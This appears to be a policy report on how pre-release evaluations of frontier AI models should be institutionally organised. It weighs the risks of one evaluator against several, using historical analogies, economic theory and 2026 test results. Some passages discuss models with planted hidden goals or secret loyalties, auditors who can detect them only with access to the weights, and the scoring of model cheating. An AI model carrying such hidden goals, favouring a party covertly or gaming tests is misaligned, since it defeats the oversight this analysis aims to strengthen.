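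The transport board's system also depends on recommendations, which an AI evaluator would do better to avoid, so the duty could apply to findings instead. If a model crossed a threshold the government had set in advance, a named official would have two weeks to state what the government would do in response and why. The evaluator would publish the answer next to the finding, with any dangerous details removed. The law has to name one official because at least four departments and White House offices were involved in the Mythos case, and each could have left the answer to another.

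Under such a rule, the commerce secretary might have had to explain how the controls on Mythos and Fable followed from the centre's tests. He could still have decided for other reasons and found a technical justification afterwards, but the centre's staff, members of Congress and Anthropic could have compared his explanation with the scores.

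## Would a single evaluator become a monopoly source of information?

Even an official who must answer a finding may be unable to tell whether it is right. A single official source becomes an information monopoly only when decision-makers depend on it and can't check it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics alone produces the official jobs figures, but economists can compare its survey with counts from employers' tax records. In 2024 several banks predicted a large downward correction before the bureau announced it. A single AI evaluator would be a monopoly only if nobody could check its findings in a similar way.

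### How one evaluator could become the only source

The most obvious cause of a monopoly is exclusive access, such as the head start of up to 30 days that the June 2026 executive order offers the US government. If no other outsider has the model during that period, only the developer or another part of the government could notice a mistake in the tests.

An evaluator with deep access to a model can keep its advantage over outsiders long after the model's release. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only if they had the model's weights and training data, and a team that could only send queries failed. A university with an ordinary customer's account would therefore struggle to check an official finding that a model has no hidden goal.

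Secrecy can have the same effect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. She accepts that classified tests stop adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect, but adds that developers' own staff may not learn the results if they lack a security clearance. The engineers most likely to spot a faulty test of their model might never see the test.

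Expertise is also scarce. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, that no group of practitioners yet has real experience of evaluating general-purpose AI in use. That is too strong for frontier testing, since AISI alone has over 100 technical staff. But few people have tested an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and they learned how by doing it. If only one organisation gets to do such tests, after a few years its staff may be the only outsiders who can judge whether a test is good, leaving no other outsiders able to check its work. Relins and Birks want a central body with authority over AI in policing, which might make better use of scarce experts but would also concentrate them further.

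An evaluator's official standing can make other findings count for less, even when they are better. A minister who turns out to be wrong can say he took official advice if he followed the national evaluator, but not if he preferred a university's finding. Companies and insurers have similar reasons to follow the official body. Londoño asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim could still be liable for the damage if the government had approved the model. A court might decide that it could, but the developer would certainly cite the approval in its defence.

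### What could go wrong

A single evaluator's honest mistakes could go unnoticed. Readers know how much METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on the scoring of cheating only because METR published all three estimates. A sole evaluator with a classified report could have used one scoring rule without anyone objecting. If that rule was wrong, the same mistake would affect the next model's result too, and the consistent results might make the test look reliable.

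An evaluator without rivals could also withhold or slant a finding with little risk. After the US centre reportedly stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026, the public could still learn about vulnerabilities that AISI had found in American models, because the developers listed them in their documentation. Without AISI, the public would have had no other government's findings to replace the US centre's.

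If there is only one evaluator, a developer that wants a lenient verdict has only one organisation to court, for example by promising future jobs or better access. Governments can also put pressure on developers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that without shared standards for access, each company has to negotiate alone with the US government and may be unable to refuse its requests.

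Spies would be interested in an evaluator that held unreleased models and instructions for defeating their safeguards. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely believed to come from the National Security Agency. Other hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. But having several evaluators would put the same secrets in more places, so the risk of espionage is a weak reason to have more than one. It is a better reason to test models on the developer's own computers and keep as little as possible afterwards.

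### Niskanen's model of a monopoly bureau

The only supplier of a public service may also be able to overcharge for it. The economist William Niskanen set out this theory in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that the head of a government bureau wants the largest possible budget, because a bigger budget brings more staff and prestige. The legislature knows how much it values the service but not how much the service costs to provide. The bureau can therefore offer a fixed amount of work for a fixed budget, and the legislature has to accept the offer or go without the service.

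Suppose the first model test each year is worth $3 million to Congress, and each further test is worth $50,000 less than the one before. Every test costs $2 million. Congress should buy about 20 tests, because after that a test is worth no more than it costs.

| Package | Worth to Congress | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tests | $50.5m | $40m | $10.5m |
| 40 tests | $81m | $80m | $1m |

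A budget-seeking evaluator would offer Congress 40 tests or none. Congress would accept because the 40 tests together are worth $1 million more than they cost, even though the 40th test is worth only about $1 million and costs twice that.

Critics have challenged almost every part of this model. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued in 1974 that officials care more about having spare money to spend as they like than about the size of their agency. Such an evaluator would run 20 tests, charge $50 million and spend the extra $10 million on its favourite research. Niskanen later accepted much of this criticism. Gary Miller and Terry Moe argued in 1983 that his model made the legislature too passive. If Congress asked for a price per test before revealing how many it wanted, the evaluator would lose much of its advantage. Patrick Dunleavy argued in 1991 that senior officials often prefer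 a small office with interesting work near the centre of power to a large one.

The US centre doesn't look like Niskanen's bureau. Congress gives it far less money than IFP thinks it needs for its existing tasks. Congress can also compare the centre's costs with IFP's estimate and AISI's budget, so it would be hard for the centre to hide what a test costs.

Congress would find it harder to check how much the tests are worth. The simple version of the model treats that value as fixed, but an AI evaluator supplies much of the evidence Congress uses to judge it. An evaluator that wants more money therefore has a reason to make AI models look dangerous, and without another source Congress couldn't easily tell whether it was exaggerating.

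### The warnings of 2026

Dean Ball, the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, criticised the June order when President Trump signed it. In an interview later that month on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), he said the order could lead to officials secretly deciding what to restrict, while the public doesn't know what the best models can do. He thought a government monopoly on frontier AI would threaten civil liberties under any president.

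Ball also made a practical argument, that a small closed group would make worse decisions than an open debate. He compared society to a computer that works on many parts of a problem at once, because companies, researchers and legislators can all help work out how to handle a new ability. He estimated that the new rules were instead made by about 20 people, 15 of whom knew little about AI. He didn't blame officials for improvising, and he called the NSA excellent at cybersecurity.

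By then Ball had agreed to join OpenAI, as Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported on 18 June. His start date was 6 July, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). OpenAI has a commercial interest in releasing models quickly and widely. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball explained that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. But a senior official and an adviser attacked Ball's views in July, which might hurt OpenAI by complicating its relations with the administration, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

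Ball's argument combines a monopoly on knowing what a model can do with a monopoly on using it. The order's testing period could create a monopoly on knowledge for a month, but a monopoly on use would require the government to block a release, as it briefly did with Mythos and Fable. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent his directive to Anthropic on 12 June. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, the department restored access for selected partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June.

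The directive could also have stopped another government from checking the American tests. RUSI quotes the directive's ban on access by "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, wording that covered AISI's British staff. It is unclear whether AISI lost access, but the commerce secretary could evidently remove an important rival to the American evaluators with a single letter.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published the article by Dillingham and colleagues. Ball is still a non-resident fellow there, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball*, so the two arguments may not be fully independent. Dillingham and colleagues worry about a model that secretly favours one person or organisation whenever it can. Government agencies would want to catch a model that favoured its developer or a foreign state, but they have no such incentive if it favoured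 the president or the agencies themselves.

AI companies also have reasons to please the executive branch. It controls export licences for chips and can bring competition cases, and in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. Dillingham and colleagues argue that a developer might bias its model without being asked, just as other regulated companies learn to anticipate what officials want. They would therefore give the testing to a body that answers to Congress.

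*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, the Foundation for American Innovation's longer version of the article, adds that the access a government uses to check a model also lets it shape the model. This exaggerates the role of testing. Querying a copy of a model doesn't change the developer's version, and a company could learn what officials want just as easily while negotiating a contract. The article also gives no example of a real model with a secret loyalty to a government, but its argument about incentives doesn't depend on one, because a government won't find such a loyalty if it never looks.

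Londoño, of the Cato Institute, objects mainly to secret approvals. He argues that the point of testing is to give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims. If the government hides its criteria and results, people have to take its word as well as the developer's. They may suspect that an approval rewards a political ally or that a refusal punishes an opponent, and even an honest evaluator couldn't prove them wrong.

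Londoño concludes that a framework which raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. This goes too far, because a confidential test can still lead a developer to repair its model, as AISI's test of GPT-5 did. But he is right that a confidential test gives the public little reason to trust the repaired model.

### Who can test a model before its release?

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

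| Organisation | Access before release | Terms | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Complete, including models they never release | Their own | What they choose to publish or the law requires |
| US evaluation centre | Models from at least five developers | Voluntary agreements | Very little since June |
| NSA, Treasury and CISA | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Voluntary, under the June order | No right to any results; the tests are classified |
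| UK AISI | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft | Voluntary agreements | Selected findings |
| EU AI Office | No confirmed testing before release | Legal power to demand access once a model is on the market | Little so far |
| METR and other private evaluators | Some models, case by case | Agreement with the developer, which may review the report | Often a detailed report |
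| Cybersecurity firms and researchers | Some models that are good at hacking | Chosen by the developer, or jointly with the government under the June order | Software flaws they disclose |

No evaluator has a monopoly on all information about frontier AI, but the number of sources depends on the question. Several organisations can report on how well a model hacks, but only the NSA's director can decide whether it meets the classified threshold in the June order. If finding a model's hidden goal requires its weights and training data, the developer may be the only one able to look for it.

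The number of sources also differs between the White House and Congress. The White House can compare results from the NSA, the US evaluation centre and the developers. Congress has no tester of its own, and the order doesn't entitle it to an unclassified summary of the NSA's results. An evaluation that is one of several sources for the president could therefore be the only official source for Congress.

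Most of these arrangements also need the developer's consent. A developer that refused access to every evaluator but one would give that evaluator a monopoly without any government action. Other evaluators would have trouble objecting because, as RUSI notes, there is no agreed definition of "adequate" access. The EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside testers "appropriate access" but doesn't define the term.

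### Do developers already have the monopoly?

Before any outsider tests a model, its developer is the only source of information about it. A public evaluator can therefore weaken an existing monopoly instead of creating a new one. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the Trump administration, gives good evidence for this view. It estimates that in early 2026 the best models inside AI companies were about two months ahead of those available to the public. The gap can be longer. OpenAI released its o3 model four months after announcing it in December 2024.

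The institute argues that the June order's testing programme covers only models that a developer plans to release, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for months without telling the government. Safe Superintelligence, founded by a former OpenAI chief scientist, has never released a model. The order does let officials decide whether a model "under development" is covered, but it is unclear whether they could test it at that stage. The institute wants developers to disclose any model that matches or beats their own best, even if they don't plan to release it.

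This reply works only if the evaluator does its own tests. If it mostly repeats the developer's figures, its report doesn't give decision-makers a second source. The reply also works better for officials who see the results than for everyone else. When the government tests a model and classifies the findings, the public has to trust both the government and the developer without being able to check either.

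An evaluator could also weaken the developers' monopoly on information and then gain one itself. Hickok notes that the June order lets an intelligence agency help decide which outside organisations get early access to the most capable models. Those organisations are the most likely to find mistakes in the agency's tests. The agency could leave out its critics, so a body that tests models should have no say in who else may test them.

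### Why an independent evaluator could still be a monopoly

The Federal Reserve is much more separate from politicians than any AI evaluator. By law, a president can dismiss its governors only for cause, and Congress doesn't set its budget. Its examiners see banks' internal records, and the ratings they give are secret. They rated Silicon Valley Bank as satisfactory until the summer of 2022, and it collapsed in March 2023. The Fed's review found that its supervisors had not appreciated how serious the bank's problems were. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, and its depositors had no way of knowing this. The only useful check came from the bank's published accounts, where some investors had noticed large losses.

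CAISI was far less independent when it assessed GLM-5.2 in July 2026, but it had much less of a monopoly because anyone could download the model and repeat the public tests. Readers had to rely on CAISI only for its private tests, such as the one it used to dispute Z.ai's claims about coding.

A single evaluator becomes a monopoly when nobody else can get the access needed to answer the same question and readers can't see enough of its work to judge it. It can remain one if almost everyone with the skill to challenge its findings works for the evaluator or the developers. A protected director and a secure budget make it harder for ministers to change a finding, but they don't let anyone else repeat the test. They may make the problem worse, because people ask for less proof from a body they trust. Letting the evaluator decide what to publish would help more, because it could release enough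 for others to check its work, but it could also choose not to.

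## Do several evaluators inform better than one?

A second evaluator with similar access could repeat the first one's tests and end its monopoly. Whether decision-makers would learn more depends on how often the two evaluators make the same mistakes and on what the government does when they disagree.

### Two evaluators in numbers

Suppose two evaluators each miss 20 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly object to 10 per cent of safe ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the government issues a warning whenever either evaluator objects, it fails to warn about a dangerous model only when both miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time.

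But the developer might need a pass from only one of them. A dangerous model then fails only if both evaluators catch it, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time. It gets through the other 36 per cent of the time, almost twice as often as with a single evaluator.

Real evaluators often share tests, data or assumptions, so their mistakes are related. Suppose two evaluators each miss 20 per cent of dangerous models, and half of those misses have a common cause, such as a flawed set of questions that both use. Both therefore miss the same 10 per cent. Each also misses one in nine of the remaining 90 per cent for reasons of its own. If these other misses are independent, both evaluators miss 1/9 × 1/9 of that 90 per cent by coincidence, or about 1 per cent of all dangerous models. In total, both miss about 11 per cent.

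| Arrangement | Dangerous models missed, unrelated mistakes | Dangerous models missed, half with a common cause | Safe models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Two, and either can trigger a warning | 4% | 11% | 19% |
| Two, and one pass is enough | 36% | 29% | 1% |

The last column applies only if the false alarms are unrelated. A third evaluator would cut the 4 per cent to less than 1 per cent, but would cut the 11 per cent only to about 10, and adding more evaluators who use the same questions could not bring it below that. Giving the second evaluator a different test would be better than hiring a third.

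Some of the extra warnings are false alarms. If 200 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, a single evaluator misses 40 of them and flags 80 safe models. Two evaluators that make some of the same mistakes miss about 22 and flag 152 safe ones. The government therefore delays about four more safe models for each extra dangerous one it catches. That trade-off may be acceptable for biological weapons but not for minor fraud.

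It could do better by re-examining the models on which the two evaluators disagree. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree about 208 of the 1,000 models, and rechecking those would probably find many of the errors on both sides. With only one evaluator, there would be no disagreements to show which results to recheck.

### Rival experts in economic theory

These calculations assume that evaluators report what they find. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied experts who slant their advice. They added a second expert to a model like Crawford and Sobel's, in which an adviser can say anything without proof. Both experts know the truth, and the second speaks after hearing the first.

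A decision-maker who consults one expert gains nothing by also consulting a more biased one who leans in the same direction. Suppose two evaluators both want stricter restrictions than the minister does. If the first exaggerates a danger, the second benefits from the exaggeration and has little reason to correct it, whereas an expert who wants looser restrictions would. Krishna and Morgan found that consulting two experts with opposite leanings always helps, and that the decision-maker can learn the whole truth if the experts have a chance to rebut each other.

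On this theory, a cautious safety institute and an agency that promotes AI might inform a minister better than two safety institutes would. But the minister has to know which way each one leans, and the two must not be able to strike a deal with each other. The theory also assumes that both evaluators already know how dangerous the model is, so it leaves out the main practical reason for a second test, which is that the first evaluator may have made an honest mistake.

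Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica, in *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), studied a case closer to AI testing, in which experts choose what evidence to produce but can't fake it. They found that competition can reduce what the decision-maker learns. This is ruled out only if each expert could, acting alone, add any further evidence to what the others have produced.

AI evaluators rarely meet that condition. An evaluator with only a customer's account can't provide evidence about a hidden goal that can be detected only by examining the model's weights, even if it wants to prove a rival wrong. Equal access therefore matters more than the number of evaluators.

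### Team B and the Soviet estimates

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let three panels of outsiders study the same secret evidence on Soviet forces that the agency's analysts had used. Members of the president's intelligence advisory board had complained that the official estimates were too hopeful. They had some grounds, because in the 1960s the agency had underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build.

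The best-known panel, usually called Team B, studied Soviet aims. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes chaired it, and the organisers deliberately picked members known for a gloomier view than the CIA's. The panel concluded that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the CIA of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. That was a fair criticism of the CIA's method, even if the panel's own conclusions were wrong.

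The panel's estimates were inaccurate. It thought the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had about 235. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed a way to detect submarines without using sound, and suggested that this absence might mean it had, an argument that no evidence could refute. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, later judged that nearly all of the panel's criticisms were wrong and that the errors always exaggerated the threat. He may have been inclined to side with the agency, but the bomber figures support him.

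The official analysts were also wrong. A 1989 CIA review found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces, so Team B was pushing for higher estimates when they were already too high. A panel of optimists would have been more useful, although nobody could have known that in 1976. It would have been safer to choose rivals who used different methods and whose conclusions were not known in advance, or to appoint a panel on each side.

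The panel's conclusions soon leaked to the press. Several members joined a campaign against arms-control agreements with the Soviet Union, so opponents of those agreements could now cite an official rival to the CIA.

### The split over glyphosate

In March 2015 the UN's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the EU's food safety authority, EFSA, concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people, and many readers thought one of the two agencies had to be wrong.

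But they had asked different questions. IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, however high. EFSA also had to work out how much people could safely eat, and set a limit of 0.5 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight. IARC considered the products farmers spray, which contain other chemicals too, whereas EFSA assessed pure glyphosate. IARC used only published evidence, while EFSA also used unpublished studies from manufacturers.

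The different questions only partly explain the disagreement, because EFSA also judged whether glyphosate could cause cancer at all. The two bodies interpreted some of the same animal experiments differently. IARC gave weight to signs that tumours became more common as the dose rose. EFSA put more weight on comparisons between each treated group and the untreated animals, and on how often such tumours occur naturally.

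The disagreement usefully drew attention to EFSA's reliance on studies that outsiders couldn't read, and helped bring about the EU's 2019 reform. But it also let each side quote the body it preferred. Lawyers for American cancer patients relied on IARC, while the manufacturer cited EFSA and other regulators. Two AI evaluators could cause the same confusion if one reported what a model can do without safeguards and the other reported what an ordinary customer can get it to do. Both could be right, so each should state the question it tested when it reports its results.

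### Credit ratings and evaluator shopping

A developer that can choose its evaluator may go to the most lenient one, which is known as evaluator shopping. The best-known example is credit ratings. Since the 1970s, companies that sell bonds have mostly paid the agencies that rate those bonds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling a package of mortgages could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and pay only for the ratings it liked. Nguyen and colleagues consider this the closest analogy to AI companies that fund their own evaluators.

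The official American inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Ratings shopping was part of the reason, but the agencies also shared an assumption that house prices wouldn't fall across the whole country at once, so an honest second rating could have been just as wrong as the first.

Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn isolated the effect of competition better in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). They studied ordinary company bonds as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Where Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings predicted defaults less well.

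Competition can lead to stricter standards. When Standard & Poor's began rating insurance companies, a business A.M. Best had dominated, it applied stricter standards than A.M. Best did. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips found in a 2012 study that insurers stronger than others with the same A.M. Best rating tended to seek an S&P rating as well, because it set them apart. A strict AI evaluator could attract safe developers in the same way if customers or insurers cared about the difference.

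Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment with the regulator, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. According to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), these auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. The factories also polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the factories' choice of auditor.

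Developers who can choose their evaluator may shop for a lenient one. This is a particular danger with licensed private evaluators, which depend on developers for income. A public body has less to gain from a lenient verdict, but it may still want a developer to come back with its next model.

### Joint tests by national institutes

Public evaluators in several countries already work together. Their network, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Commission, according to the AI Security Institute. The network's current name refers to measurement and science instead of safety.

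The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first joint testing exercise in November 2024, using two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. Members documented their methods so that they could see how differences in method changed the results. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes a second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. English-speaking testers could easily miss faults that appear in other languages. A third exercise covered AI agents, which use software tools to act on their own. The AI Security Institute lists nine participants, and the United States is not among them.

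The exercises are meant to establish common practices, which make results easier to compare but shared mistakes more likely. In its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI used Inspect for a science test and for its own version of ExploitBench, which tests a model's ability to build attacks on Chrome. A fault in Inspect could therefore mislead both governments. Inside the United States, CAISSI has a mandate to develop testing methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies, so those agencies' results may be less independent of each other than they seem.

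In July 2026 the British and American bodies published a joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was the second assessment of a Chinese model that CAISI published after the reported halt in June, which fits the theory that the halt exempted such models.

A model fully solves an ExploitBench task when it can run any code it chooses on the target. Kimi K3 fully solved none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so on 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average.

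The two bodies published their joint report a week after Kimi K3 came out and before its weights became public, so defenders had some warning. Working together probably helped them move quickly. But a joint report gives readers one opinion instead of two independent ones. The report also bases its overall estimate of the model's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so a problem with that test would affect the whole estimate.

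The joint report contains a small example of how such a problem could arise. It gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 per cent on ExploitBench, but CAISI's own report, released six days earlier, gave it 21.4 per cent, with a margin of error of about one point. The joint report doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to affect the main conclusion but would matter if a government had set a threshold at 23 per cent.

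### How far behind are Chinese open-weight models?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, so several organisations have measured how far such models lag behind the best closed ones, which developers keep on their own computers. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The lag is roughly how long defenders have before anyone can use today's most dangerous abilities without safeguards.

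The estimates below all date from 2026.

| Who measured | What they compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its V4 Pro model, on tests it chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro, on nine tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber tests only | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, short cyber tasks | 4 and 5 months |
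| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months, and more than 7 |
| Epoch AI | The best open-weight models since January, on a general index | 4 months on average |

An outside test can add to what a developer reports, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On CAISI's combined scale, Opus 4.6 had about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro did well at mathematics, beating Opus 4.6 on all three tests, but much worse on a private programming test that the developer couldn't have trained it for.

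CAISI had a reason to find a large gap. It evaluates Chinese models under an instruction in President Trump's AI Action Plan, as NIST acknowledged in an earlier report on DeepSeek. Its mandate also includes securing American dominance of international standards. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarks that the centre probably has a political agenda. But CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it couldn't pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. It could still have favoured fields in which American models are strong, and its decision to weight five fields equally affects the size of the gap.

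A second evaluator makes that suspicion easier to assess. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) used 70 of the institute's own short tasks and found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6. CAISI had reached the same result on its own cyber tests. The British institute has no mandate to prove American superiority, so a reader who distrusts CAISI can trust its finding more. However, the agreement covers only hacking and doesn't show whether CAISI's overall ranking is right.

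AISI's own results vary with the task. Its headline range is four to seven months, but on the simulated network attack V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new. AISI gives that test less weight because the test used few simulated networks. It also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it didn't try everything that might improve their scores.

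Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. Its average of four months does not show how uncertain the results for individual models are. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, with an interval from about 148 to 159. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and GPT-5.5, released three days later. The comparison is probably less uncertain than this suggests, because some errors in the index are likely to move every model's score in the same direction.

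The sources also disagree on the trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025, while Epoch's average gap grew slightly from an earlier three months. CAISI's chart showed a widening gap between American and Chinese models, but The Decoder pointed to an index from the company Artificial Analysis on which the gap stayed about the same. These findings can all be true, since they cover different abilities, dates and groups of models. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a later Epoch estimate that puts the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

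Some of the apparent agreement may also be misleading. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimates the gap at 4.4 months, and notes that this is in line with Epoch's estimate. Mozilla derived its figure from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, so any fault in METR's tests would also affect Mozilla's estimate. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, so it has an interest in finding a small gap.

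Even the definition of a lag can bias the estimate. The usual method is to find the first closed model to reach a given score and count the months until an open one matches it. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to cross a threshold is often a little lucky. Testers usually try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to be lucky and makes the lag look longer. Two evaluators who used this method would share the error, even if they wrote their own tests.

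### How the set-up changes a score

A single evaluator can also produce very different results for the same model, because a score depends on the instructions, software tools and computing budget the model gets. CAISI reports that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably for these reasons. In a hypothetical example, a model solves 60 per cent of a test's tasks with the evaluator's standard set-up and 95 per cent with its developer's tools.

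The lower score gives a fairer comparison with other developers' models if the evaluator tested them all with the standard set-up. The higher score may better indicate what the model can do for someone who uses the developer's tools. A government deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold should usually look at the higher score, because an attacker would use whatever set-up worked best.

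If two evaluators each published one of these scores, readers would see a 35-point disagreement and might suspect incompetence or bias. If one evaluator published both, readers would learn more, because they could see that the difference came from the set-up. Evaluators will often disagree for such reasons because they have few agreed methods. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from developers, although experts have not agreed on what that is.

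### What a second evaluator costs

Few people can test frontier models well, and a second evaluator may have to hire them from the first. In the invented example, suppose that dividing the staff raises each evaluator's miss rate from 20 to 30 per cent, and that half of the misses still have a common cause. If an objection from either evaluator triggers a warning, the two together would miss about 18 per cent, only slightly less than the 20 per cent that one full-strength evaluator would miss. If each missed more than a third, the two together would miss more than the full-strength evaluator. Two weak evaluators would also raise more false alarms.

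The case for a second evaluator is stronger when it is in another country, because it has its own staff and budget. The British and American evaluators can check each other's work without dividing either team, as long as both keep their access to the models. The June 2026 directive on Mythos and Fable showed how easily one government could put that access in doubt.

Each extra evaluator is also another place secrets can leak from. Nguyen and colleagues expect a body with early access to every developer's models to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. If each of four evaluators independently had a 2 per cent chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 8 per cent. A second evaluator should therefore get deep access only for questions that require it, such as whether a model has hidden goals.

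Disagreement between evaluators also lets officials choose the answer they like, and they have many estimates of China's lag in AI to choose from. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. A two-month lead would leave almost no room to slow down, while an eight-month lead would leave some. After Kimi K3 topped a popular coding ranking in July, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that America couldn't afford to slow down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The joint British and American test that month found the same model well behind at hacking.

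Better measurements might not change officials' minds. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that none of the people asked in Washington could say how large a lead over China would be enough. Qian argues that officials worried about China pick evidence that confirms their fears, even though evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones. A single evaluator wouldn't stop this, since officials could still cite China's electricity supply or its number of engineers. Similarly, the dissent in the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq did little to restrain officials who preferred the majority view.

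Governments can limit this freedom by deciding in advance how to combine the results. For example, they could require a closer examination if either evaluator objects, and bar developers from discarding a result by going to another evaluator. The evaluators should test separately and finalize their scores before seeing each other's, so that one doesn't follow the other. They could then exchange set-ups, rerun the tests on which they differ and publish a joint explanation of why their results differed. An official could still prefer one score, but would have to defend the question, tasks or assumptions behind it.

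## Which institutional designs have been proposed?

Most current proposals are American, because the leading developers are in the United States and no American law specifies what the evaluation centre must do or who may interfere with it. The proposals range from a small government office to an auditor that the developer hires. They differ mainly in who could suppress a finding, who would have to act on it, and who else could check it. Nearly every sponsor would gain something from the design it prefers.

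### The AI Security and Innovation Act

The most modest proposal, writing the centre into law, also has the broadest support. The House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to do this, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), in June 2026, according to Roll Call (2026). Modern Action, a website that tracks bills, gives the vote as 29 to 0 and shows no later action. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take office on 3 January. A bipartisan Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would also write the centre into law, MeriTalk reports.

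The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, keeps the centre inside NIST and gives it no power over developers. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. The director "may" publish an evaluation but would not have to. The bill would therefore not have prevented June's reported halt in publication. Officials could order another halt, and the secretary could dismiss a director who refused.

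The bill would also bar the centre from publishing information from a developer without the developer's consent, and bar any American government, federal or local, from using that information to regulate the developer. The bill doesn't specify whether this covers scores from the centre's own tests of the developer's model, though a company with a bad score would probably argue that it does.

Nobody would have to act on the centre's findings, but the director would be entitled to join any White House process on AI policy and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. These rights might have helped when the government restricted Mythos and Fable, although presidential advisers can also settle a matter by telephone. The director could share information with similar bodies abroad, except in adversary countries, so AISI could check some of the centre's work.

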